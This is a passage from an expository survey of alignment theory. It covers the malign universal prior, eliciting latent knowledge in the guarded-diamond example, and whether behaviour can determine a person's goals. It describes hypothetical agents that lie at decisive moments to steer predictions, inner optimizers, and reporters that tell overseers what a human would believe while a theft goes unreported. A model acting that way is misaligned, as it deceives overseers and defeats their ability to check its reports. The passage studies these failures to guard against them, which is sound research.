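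The simulated agents must also want to influence other universes. Reasoners who found that their physics was simple could infer that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior, and they might use this to gain resources elsewhere. If only one civilization in a thousand tried, the theories in which agents steer the prior would need only about ten extra bits. Mark Xu argues that civilizations with opposite aims would not necessarily cancel each other out, because a theory's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilization that cares about a given decision may dominate. Wyeth doubts the motive and suspects that caring so much about influencing other mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake.

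The inhabitants then have to control the part of their universe that the program reads out. Mark Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron, but nothing on the Moon would tell us that the program exists. Inhabitants have to guess at the readout. If the readout rule *r* has probability *q(r)* and they manage to control it with probability *g(r)*, the steering theories have the weight

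$$w_{\text{steer}} = w_{\text{universe}} \sum_r q(r)\, g(r)$$

The agents' guesses can't raise this weight above the total weight of the readouts they could control. Christiano replies that the rival theories face the same difficulty, because a program that reads out a particular camera on Earth also uses an awkward readout. Nobody has calculated whether the controllable readouts have more total weight than that camera's readout.

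The inhabitants gain weight by controlling the readout only if they predict the data well. They have an advantage because they can concentrate on cases where influence is useful. Mark Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, concentrating on those cases gains them 30 to 40 bits over a theory that must single out the same observer without this information.

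Wyeth thinks the simulators may also gain some bits on the pointer, since they would simulate only decision makers, whereas the ordinary theory has to pick out an inhabited planet from the stars and dust. Running more simulations would not give the same advantage, because singling out one of a trillion equally accessible copies takes about 40 more bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion.

The inhabitants would quickly lose a 40-bit advantage if their predictions were worse than the ordinary theory's. Over the 123,000 actions in the example, they would lose it if they needed more than about 0.0003 extra bits per action. If they predicted us with goal-based models at 0.63 bits per action, they would lose it after 176 actions. To keep it, they would have to simulate us in nearly full detail.

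In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that the inhabitants of a simulated universe could control a readout from the universal prior. No inhabitant of a computable universe can calculate that prior, so they could only study people who use a workable approximation to it. A simulation of those people would contain, several layers down, a copy of the program that runs the inhabitants' own universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the simulation reached the readout the inhabitants hoped to control, that moment would already be in their past. People who need answers soon would also use a prior that favours fast programs, which would give little weight to a program that has to run a whole universe first.

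A commenter on the post compares the inhabitants to an expert who competes with nine others to advise a government. The expert can guess what will win the government's trust without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist answered that even a tiny approximation error could change the result completely, because the prior contains the beings who are reasoning about it. The comparison shows that rough knowledge can be enough to influence a decision, but not that it can match an emulation's accuracy over 123,000 actions.

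The argument ends with the inhabitants making a false prediction when a decision depends on it. One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then lies must be longer than one that is always correct. Mark Xu replies that the lie adds no length, because it follows from the inhabitants' own plans and nobody has to write it into the program. Wyeth notes that as important moments pass without interference, a learner would gradually become confident that it isn't in such a simulation. But this could take many years, and the worry could still affect its predictions at important moments.

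### If the theory states only the inhabitants' goals

Most of these premises depend on the theory computing its inhabitants in full. The table shows what happens if the theory instead describes them only by their goals.

| Premise | With goals only |
|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve inside a short program | Fails, because the theory has to state each agent it contains |
| They want to influence people who use the prior | Holds only if the theory states that aim |
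| They control what the program reads out | Holds only if their beliefs cover the program that runs them |
| They predict the data accurately | Depends on the planner |
| They mislead at the right moment | Possible, but takes extra bits to state |

The objection about length holds for a goal-based model. Suppose it takes 60 bits to give the nurse a second aim, misleading whoever reads the prediction, and a date to act on it. The ordinary model of the nurse then starts with 2^60 (about 10^18) times as much weight as the deceptive one. Both make the same predictions until that date, so earlier data cannot close the gap. Wyeth similarly argues that a program for a universe that specifies intelligence outright, instead of letting it evolve, has no advantage over a program that points directly at the real observer.

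Compact models don't remove every version of the problem, since the learner can reason about who might be simulating it. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that Christiano's worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. He imagines an honest oracle that has to predict which choice humanity's President will approve of ten years later, going to war with aliens or giving in to them. Ordinary reasoning strongly favours war, but the oracle then wonders whether it is more likely to be in a simulation. If it concludes that it is, its answer depends on what the simulators want to happen.

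A review of Mark Xu's post similarly argues that the problem arises only if the learner favors simple explanations, states its theories directly in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to estimate what civilizations in simple universes would want. A learner can make that estimate with goal-based models of those civilizations, without simulating any of their members. The review leaves the formal analysis for later.

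Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument but now takes this part of it more seriously. Solomonoff's learner isn't inclined to expect that its predictions come from a machine inside the world it predicts, so evidence that they do could lead it to strange conclusions. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

### What a time penalty changes

The computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of running time to program length:

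$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \to x}\,\big[\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\big]$$

Filan and colleagues use the bracketed quantity as the length in their speed prior. If running the universe until today takes 10^120 steps, the penalty is 399 bits. The goal-based model needs about 2^37 steps for its 123,000 actions, a penalty of 37 bits. Because of the 362-bit difference, the physical theory takes the lead about 1,600 actions later, a delay of less than two days of records. A second universe that simulated ours in 10^20 times as many steps would add only 66 bits. A logarithmic penalty therefore leaves short, slow theories competitive, including theories whose inhabitants might steer the predictions.

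One of Filan and colleagues' theorems seems to contradict this, because it shows that slow programs contribute a vanishing share of the weight as the data grow. But the theorem applies only if a single fast program reproduces all the data without a mistake, which no goal-based model does. It also covers only programs whose running time grows faster than the fast program's, so a program that is slower by a constant factor can keep its weight.

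Schmidhuber's version doubles the weight on length, so it penalises short theories even less for being slow. Filan and colleagues show that both priors make only about log *n* errors on *n* observations if some efficient program determines the data exactly. For data that involve chance, they prove a useful bound for their own prior but not for Schmidhuber's. Their method leaves an extra term in the bound for his prior, as large as the total unpredictability of the data, and they suspect that no comparable bound holds. This gap is serious for a learner that predicts people, because data about people involve chance.

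A fixed time limit is much stricter. Filan and colleagues contrast their prior with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 predictor, which runs in polynomial time but requires its user to choose the limit in advance. If the limit grows with the square of the number of observations, the predictor may never learn a process whose probabilities take cubic time to compute.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any polynomial-time predictor, a polynomial-time program can generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor is then wrong every time, so no polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time sequence.

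In the constructed example, a limit that excluded emulations as well as simulated universes would also make the learner less accurate. Its loss would be 0.63 bits per action instead of 0.40, so it would assign about 15% less probability, on average, to each action people actually took.

In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one defence of strict limits is that a restricted learner, like any other mixture of theories, does worse than the best permitted program by at most about that program's length in bits. A critic replies that such a limit usually rules out our own universe as a theory, so the learner may settle on whatever efficient program works, possibly another learner with goals of its own. This program could save its few permitted errors for the moments when they would help it most.

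Mark Xu reports a similar argument from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program may solve its task by searching for another program and running it, and the search may select that program for something other than speed. Even if a strict time limit excludes simulated universes, an inner optimizer can still steer the predictions.

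## The guarded diamond and the simulated human observer

Even if no agent inside a world model tries to steer its predictions, the model can mislead people who see only part of what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

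One action sequence may keep the diamond on its pedestal, while another lets a thief take it and feeds the camera a picture of it. The two predicted videos look the same, so the search does not favor the first. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report facts that it represents but leaves out of its ordinary output.

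The obvious remedy is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It is trained only on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and a human observer can tell what happened. The hope is that it will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can check.

### Two reporters with the same training score

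Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the observer both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with probabilities for how each variable depends on others. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the observer's. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points the diamond occupies and converts them into "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what the observer would conclude from them.

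In one example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber from taking the diamond. The vault's actions include repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor represents that this can corrupt the camera, and assigns a 49% chance to tampering that makes the diamond look safe. The observer notices the memory access but doesn't understand its significance, so she puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

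Suppose the predicted video shows the diamond in place. If tampering and a successful defence are independent, the predictor's probabilities imply a 2% chance that the diamond is really there. The observer's probabilities imply about 50%, because she considers the two explanations equally likely. The direct translator would therefore report 2%, and the human simulator about 50%.

The training scenes don't show this difference. If a thief hangs a cloth over the lens, for example, the observer sees it happen and both reporters mention it. Any mistakes in her labels favour the human simulator, which copies them. Christiano and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong only if people are confident that it is, and training AI critics to point out possible mistakes. The more basic problem, in their view, is that the two reporters do equally well in training even when the labels are perfect.

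### Which observer to simulate

Choosing between the reporters partly means choosing how finely to model the human observer. The translator needs only her vocabulary, including which arrangements of matter she would call a diamond in the room. The simulator also needs her beliefs about how vaults, cameras and robbers work, and a procedure for reasoning with them, because it emulates the part of her thinking that judges videos.

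Better training data can change which observer the reporter has to simulate. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and labels the scenes using her knowledge of what she did. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and she exploits number 9. A colleague watching the video checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this colleague gives the wrong answer, but one that simulates a more patient colleague who checks all 100 gives the right answer. Using AI assistants to teach people more science has a similar effect, because the reporter can then simulate a better-informed observer. That reporter still fails when an attack depends on physics that even the best-informed person doesn't understand.

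Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would favour the translator when both reporters fit the data. They reject a proposal if they can construct one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that failure is possible but not how likely it is. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

### Penalising length

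A penalty on a reporter's length works like a simplicity prior, and whether it favours the translator depends on the predictor. The translator needs only a dictionary, which seems shorter than the theory of the world that the simulator needs. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor's representation changes. If the predictor represents a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the dictionary may need more and more steps to connect "there are two people in the room" to the predictor's variables. The simulator stays the same size because its length depends only on the observer.

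Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, the grid of cells described earlier. The imagined inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they think in terms of objects, such as a type D that has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. The translator must specify the exact pattern of cells that makes up each type of object, but the simulator needs only the object's size, behaviour and origin.

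The table uses invented numbers for five types of object. It assumes that the simulator takes 10,000 bits plus the bits needed to write down each object's size, and that each pattern fills a square and has no description shorter than one bit per cell.

| Size of each pattern | Translator, bits | Human simulator, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells | 500 | 10,033 |
| 45 × 45 cells | 10,125 | 10,055 |
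| 1,000 × 1,000 cells | 5,000,000 | 10,100 |

The human simulator is shorter at 45 or more cells a side, although the inhabitants' thinking has hardly changed. The assumption that the patterns have no shorter description matters here. A real diamond is a regular lattice of carbon atoms, which takes only a few words to describe, so some dictionary entries would stay short even in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues also concede that their example from physics cannot grow forever. They worry more about trained networks whose internal concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones at any level.

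The length penalty is even less effective when the world model covers people, because the predictor may already contain a model of the observer. The simulator could then use a short pointer to that model instead of specifying its own. Christiano and colleagues mention this reuse but do not focus on it, because a reporter prevented from doing it could still model the observer from scratch.

They also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A dictionary fits only one predictor, while the human simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. But the simulator could store a description of the intended predictor, check a few details of it before each answer, and give nonsense if they don't match. This adds little to the simulator's length if the predictor has a short description, and a simulation of simple physical laws can have one even when it contains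 an enormous number of variables.

### Penalising computing time

The simulator has to run the observer's reasoning to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator might just look the answer up. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding the reporter's running time to its training loss, a much harsher penalty than the logarithmic one in a speed prior.

The penalty still fails if the predictor is large enough. Suppose the predictor has 10^13 variables and the translator must read one in a thousand of them to answer a question, which takes 10^10 steps. If the observer's model is small enough to run in 10^8 steps, the simulator is a hundred times faster than the translator.

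Scenes that are hard for the observer to work out could reverse this result. If the operator combines five of the 100 weaknesses, the simulated observer has about 75 million combinations to check. A predictor that gets the video right has already done the relevant reasoning, and the translator can reuse it. The translator has no such advantage on some hard problems, such as an encrypted message that neither the predictor nor the observer can decrypt. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever set of training scenes could make the translator reliably need less computation than the simulated observer, but they find this approach more promising than the earlier proposals.

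Checking whether answers are consistent across many scenes would also make the simulator do more work. In the memory example, the simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, averaged over the scenes with the suspicious memory access. It reports only a 0.5% chance of both, though independent events would give about 6%. Either tampering or a safe diamond would explain why the diamond looks safe, so believing one makes the observer doubt the other. The translator reports a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance that the diamond is safe and a 0.5% chance of both, which matches what independence implies.

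A dishonest reporter could disguise this pattern if it knew where the observer's expectations were wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal those errors but take a lot of compute. An approximate model, larger than the observer's but smaller than the predictor, may be enough. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the intermediate model is twice the size of the observer's, and the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the observer's model. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 as much compute as one run of the predictor.

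### Penalising the use of late results

The video is the last thing the predictor computes, so a reporter that reads it seems more suspicious than one that reads the earlier variables about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing the reporter for its own computation and for everything the predictor must compute before the reporter can answer. If a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while the human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the rip will reveal the theft.

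This encourages the reporter to model the observer more coarsely. If the reporter knows early on that the camera will keep showing the diamond, it can tell what she will believe without simulating her reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter can stop as soon as it has a good argument that either the diamond is safe or she will think so. It can find such arguments with a fast, approximate model.

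In a constructed example, the camera freezes on an image of the diamond after three minutes, and the question is whether the diamond is still there after an hour. During training, nobody touches the diamond, so the observer's label of "yes" is correct. After training, a robber freezes the camera himself and takes the diamond in the fortieth minute because he is sure nobody will notice.

| Reporter | Model of the observer | Minutes predicted in training | Minutes predicted for the theft | Answer after the theft |
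|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Her vocabulary | 60 | 40 | No |
| Full human simulator | Her reasoning about the whole video | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Coarse human simulator | She believes what the camera shows | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The coarse simulator predicts the observer's beliefs from the intentional stance, treating her as an agent with beliefs and goals. In training, it uses one twentieth as much of the predictor's computation as the translator does, and both get the label right. The penalty rules out emulating the observer but selects a compact model of her that gives the same false answer.

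### Whether the coarse observer is safer

The coarse simulator is safer in two of the senses set out earlier, because the line "she believes what the camera shows" contains nothing that could suffer or suspect that it is in a simulation. But it doesn't protect against a search for plans that get reassuring answers. If the search treats "yes" as a sign that the diamond is safe, it will accept a theft that fools the observer, whether the reporter simulates her whole train of thought or summarises it in a line.

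The coarse model may even let more thefts through. For example, if the thief's fake screen will rip in the fiftieth minute and the observer will notice, a full simulation of her would return "no" and the search would reject the plan, but the coarse model would return "yes". A coarse model that overestimated her vigilance would instead cause the search to reject some harmless plans. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the coarse model's errors, and a time penalty does not make it err on the side of caution.

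Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. If a reporter gives a warning that a human observer would not have given, it has probably detected a real problem. This argument no longer holds if training rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

### Evidence from trained networks

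Language models offer a partial test of how long the translator's dictionary has to be. A linear probe is a simple reporter that classifies statements as true or false from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes can generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, and notes that most studies think truth is probably represented linearly. This suggests that, for at least some questions, translating current networks doesn't require the enormous dictionary of the worst case.

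A probe that scores well may still be measuring the wrong quantity. Christiano and colleagues warn that even a single neuron that appears to show whether the diamond is there may instead represent whether a human thinks it is there. On facts that informed people get right, a probe for truth and a probe for informed opinion would score the same. To tell them apart, researchers need questions on which people are confidently wrong and the network represents the right answer.

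*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a related failure in Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that separates contradictory statements. The method can sort statements by some prominent feature other than truth. The paper therefore adds distracting features to the prompts of mathematics problems and tests a wider range of methods on them, including some that train on easy problems and are intended to generalise to hard ones. A typical reader's beliefs could be a similar distracting feature, and harder to notice because they agree with the truth on most easy questions.

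Correct labels for hard cases would remove the tie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal diagrams to define honesty about variables that humans cannot observe, and shows that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give a system an incentive to answer questions honestly. In the vault, correct feedback is hardest to get when tampering succeeds. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that Bengio's research programme accepts a weaker guarantee, under which the system may withhold what it knows but people should be able to trust its confident claims.

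*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight while training a language model and tells the model how good the oversight is. In deployment, the model is supposed to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator, better than any it met in training. But it may generalise to an evaluator who is more careful than any human and still believes what the camera shows, rather than to one who sees the truth.

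## An irrational person and why behaviour does not fix goals

The reporter's answer about the vault is right or wrong because the diamond is either in the room or not. People will also ask a world model of human beings what someone wants, and it is less clear which fact would make that answer correct. For example, a woman tells her colleagues that she is dieting. She brings a salad to work and declines biscuits in the morning, but she eats cake most afternoons. She may want to lose weight and lack willpower, or she may like cake more than she minds the weight and say she is dieting because everyone else is.

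Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine an irrational agent's goals, even if we prefer simple explanations.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. Her reward *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation. Her planner *p* turns any reward into a policy, which states what she does in every situation, so the planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair is compatible with her actual policy π if

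$$p(R) = \pi$$

In this argument, the observer knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Her announcement that she is dieting is one of her actions, so every compatible pair reproduces that too.

Any reward is compatible with her policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs what she does. The table shows four compatible pairs of planner and reward, and what a helper would do for her if he treated each reward as her goal.

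| Planner | Reward | What the helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation in the afternoon | Losing weight | Keep cake out of the kitchen |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for whatever she actually does, nothing for anything else | Change nothing, since she already gets the maximum |
| Ignores the reward and carries out her policy | Zero for everything | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
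| Reverses the reward, then gives in to temptation in the afternoon | Gaining weight | Leave more cake out |

The planner in the second row never looks ahead, but it is still optimal for its reward, which gives a point at every step regardless of what came before. A contrived desire can make any behaviour optimal here, just as a contrived belief did in McGregor and colleagues' work on the intentional stance, described earlier.

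### Why brevity does not pick out the reasonable pair

A simplicity prior might seem to solve the problem, since a reward made to fit everything she does sounds very long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it need not be. They take the shortest pair that is compatible with her policy. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and the instruction to do so takes only a few bits. A second short instruction, "output this policy whatever the reward", turns the policy into the indifferent planner in the third row. A different one, "give one point if the action matches this policy", turns it into the made-to-fit reward. Hence

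$$K(\text{contrived pair}) \le K(\text{shortest compatible pair}) + c$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the pair and *c* is the length of the extra instructions. The made-to-fit reward is short because it can contain a complete planner and a complete goal as parts of its own program. The constant *c* depends on the programming language and not on the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if *c* is small. They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single digit and every other pair is enormously long.

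Every compatible pair predicts her equally well, so only their prior weights can distinguish them, and the inequality alone does not show that a simplicity prior fails. If the extra instructions take 40 bits and the sensible pair is the shortest one, the sensible pair has about a trillion times the weight of the contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a second claim, that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the shortest. They call this a conjecture and argue for it but do not prove it.

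The main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify how far each of a person's decisions departs from her interests. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate this effect from the person's taste for chocolate and wine, and do the same for every other bias and decision. The policy contains the person's choices, but not how much each bias affected them.

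The separation also depends on who makes it. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. On this view, a sensible pair includes information about the person judging the woman as well as about the woman herself.

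The conjecture is more convincing for a person with the hundreds of biases that psychologists have catalogued than for the dieter who eats cake. The shortest description of the dieter's policy may already contain a diet goal and a weakness for cake in the afternoon, since this is an efficient way to predict her. The sensible pair of goal and planner then needs only a few more bits to mark where the goal ends and the planner begins. For a person with the full set of human biases, the shortest description may not separate the goal from the planner.

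Preferring the shorter description helps less with the reversed pair, which combines the opposite goals with a planner that picks the worst option. This pair differs from the sensible one by two changes of sign, so their descriptions are about equally long. Picking the worst option is as easy to state as picking the best. The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry in a single decision, because changing the sign of both β and the options' values leaves every probability the same. A learner that considers only positive β excludes the reversed reading by assumption, although the assumption is a very natural one.

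Penalising computing time changes little. A made-to-fit reward that scores four options has to run the woman's policy four times, which adds two bits under Levin's measure from the earlier discussion of speed priors. A penalty proportional to time would be larger, but a planner that detects this kind of reward can run the policy once and return the answer. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, since one can use the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the made-to-fit reward in the rest.

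Yet people often agree about what someone's goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that what a person says about her goals when she is calm counts for more than what she does when she is tired. This would favour the diet as her goal, but her behaviour cannot show that the assumption is right.

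### What an agent variable stands for

An agent variable is a quantity in a world model that stands for an agent's goal, belief or decision. Suppose developers have labelled one "wants to lose weight". Whether its value can be wrong depends on what the variable refers to.

On Dennett's account, a person's goal is a pattern in her behaviour, and if two descriptions fit that behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. His procedure does rule out the reversed reading, in which she has the opposite goals and acts against them, because it starts from the desires a creature ought to have given its place in the world. That starting point is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

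A causal account asks what she would do if her actions had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different consequences. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time:

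$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, going right gets the mouse the cheese 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. It also goes left if the ice changes instead, so that the mouse usually slips. The experimenter can then make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, to separate the goal from the means. The mouse stops reacting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a way of reaching the cheese.

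The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gridworld test by Orseau and colleagues might wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the test is based only on what a system does, not on what it would do in other circumstances. They add that compression helps little when a system makes only one choice between two options, since no description can be much shorter than the choice itself.

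A thermostat fails the causal test because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently in that case, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

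The experimenter can run similar tests on the dieter. If the kitchen switches to a cake with no calories and she eats more of it, her choices depend on the effect on her weight. If she eats less of a tasteless cake, they depend on taste too. An observer who recorded only the number of slices would label the slices as her goal, because the labels depend on which variables the model includes. The procedure can also merge agents. Kenton and colleagues show that it treats a human and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent, and it would do the same to a couple who diet together for the same reason.

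These experiments show which outcomes her choices respond to, but not the direction in which she wants those outcomes to move. A woman who wanted to gain weight and systematically chose badly would react to the calorie-free cake the same way. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct model if, among other assumptions, every agent does the best it can in every situation. The dieter may not meet this assumption, and the woman who systematically chooses badly does not.

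A realist takes the variable to refer to something in the mechanism that produces her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

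Alice's algorithm could show the difference. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the algorithm's variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in a human brain have no names, so a researcher would first have to establish which pattern of activity represents the chance of winning.

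If the realist is right, only a model that reproduces the steps of the dieter's thinking can represent what she wants, and a goal-based model is at best a useful summary. As with the nurse at the tram stop, a learner that only has to predict does not need to settle the question.

### When observations narrow down the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour by fixing the planner in advance. This removes the contrived pairs, but some ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. They prove that for any function *v* there is exactly one reward *f* that produces the observed policy and makes *v(s)* the value of being in situation *s*:

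$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here λ is the weight on randomness, γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and *T* gives the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s'*. With ten situations and four actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent probabilities, because the four probabilities in each situation add up to one. This leaves ten numbers free, one for each situation.

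The numbers are free because immediate pleasure is hard to separate from expected consequences. Suppose λ is 1 and the dieter eats the cake 73% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of one unit for eating. She may get one unit of pleasure from the cake and not mind the weight, or she may get three units of pleasure and expect two units of later harm. A cake with no effect on weight would distinguish these explanations, because she would eat it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

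Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents have the same reward but discount the future differently, or if their actions have sufficiently different effects, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments are too similar to determine the reward in this way. An agent's behaviour does not change if we give each situation a value that she collects on entering and gives back on leaving. If adjustments of this kind can make the rewards in the two environments identical, the reward stays ambiguous.

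*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if a learner can choose any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. That freedom to choose is more plausible when the learner is studying software than when it is studying people.

Random errors can also help identify a person's goals. If she makes more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, her error rate indicates how much she prefers one over the other, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that noisy comparisons of whole courses of action determine the reward more closely than perfect comparisons do. This benefit depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited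 data.

All these results assume that the observer has the right planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that the standard planners tolerate some kinds of error, but even a mild error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues' method gets its information from knowing these two quantities, so it is most fragile when they are wrong.

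The dieter's choice depends on how she discounts the future. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that a hyperbolic curve fits their choices better. Suppose she divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*. The cake is worth 3 when she eats it, but declining it is worth 10 five days later. In the kitchen, she compares 3 with 10/6, or about 1.7, and eats the cake. Five days earlier, she compares 3/6, or 0.5, with 10/11, or about 0.9, and sincerely intends to decline.

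One reward and one extra parameter therefore explain both what she says and what she does. Under constant discounting, delaying both outcomes by five days never changes which one she prefers. An observer who assumes constant discounting has to conclude that she is lying about the diet or that her tastes change, and he infers the wrong goal.

Her beliefs are a further source of ambiguity. If she thinks carrot cake is good for losing weight, she may be following her diet perfectly. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds the third case, deriving the world model from a policy and goals. It proves that an agent can keep its losses within a certain bound across a wide enough range of simple goals only if it has learned to predict its environment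 accurately. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers agents that see only part of an environment governed partly by chance.

Deriving any one of an agent's policy, goals and beliefs requires knowing the other two. An observer of the dieter knows at most her policy, so he has to assume either her beliefs or her goals to infer the other. With an AI system that accepts instructions, experimenters can assign many goals, observe its policy for each, and infer its beliefs about the world. This does not show whether the system has goals that they did not assign.

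### Harmless ambiguity and misread intent

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward is generally harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This condition holds trivially for predicting whether the dieter will eat cake tomorrow in the same kitchen, since all compatible pairs of planner and reward make the same prediction. Under the standard planners, it also holds for computing a good policy for the environment in which the learner inferred the reward.

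The condition can fail if the effects of actions change. Suppose a slice of cake raises her weight half of the time. One candidate reward always gives zero, and another gives +1 if her weight rises and −1 if it doesn't. Both average zero, so they produce the same behaviour. If a medicine lowers the chance of weight gain to 10%, eating cake is worth −0.8 on average under the second reward and still zero under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's effects have changed, rewards that fitted the old data perfectly can give that action any average value. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself.

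The ambiguity is also serious when someone acts on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals to a helper who knows nothing about the planner. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which he falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The person's behaviour is compatible with every reward, so it cannot rule this one out.

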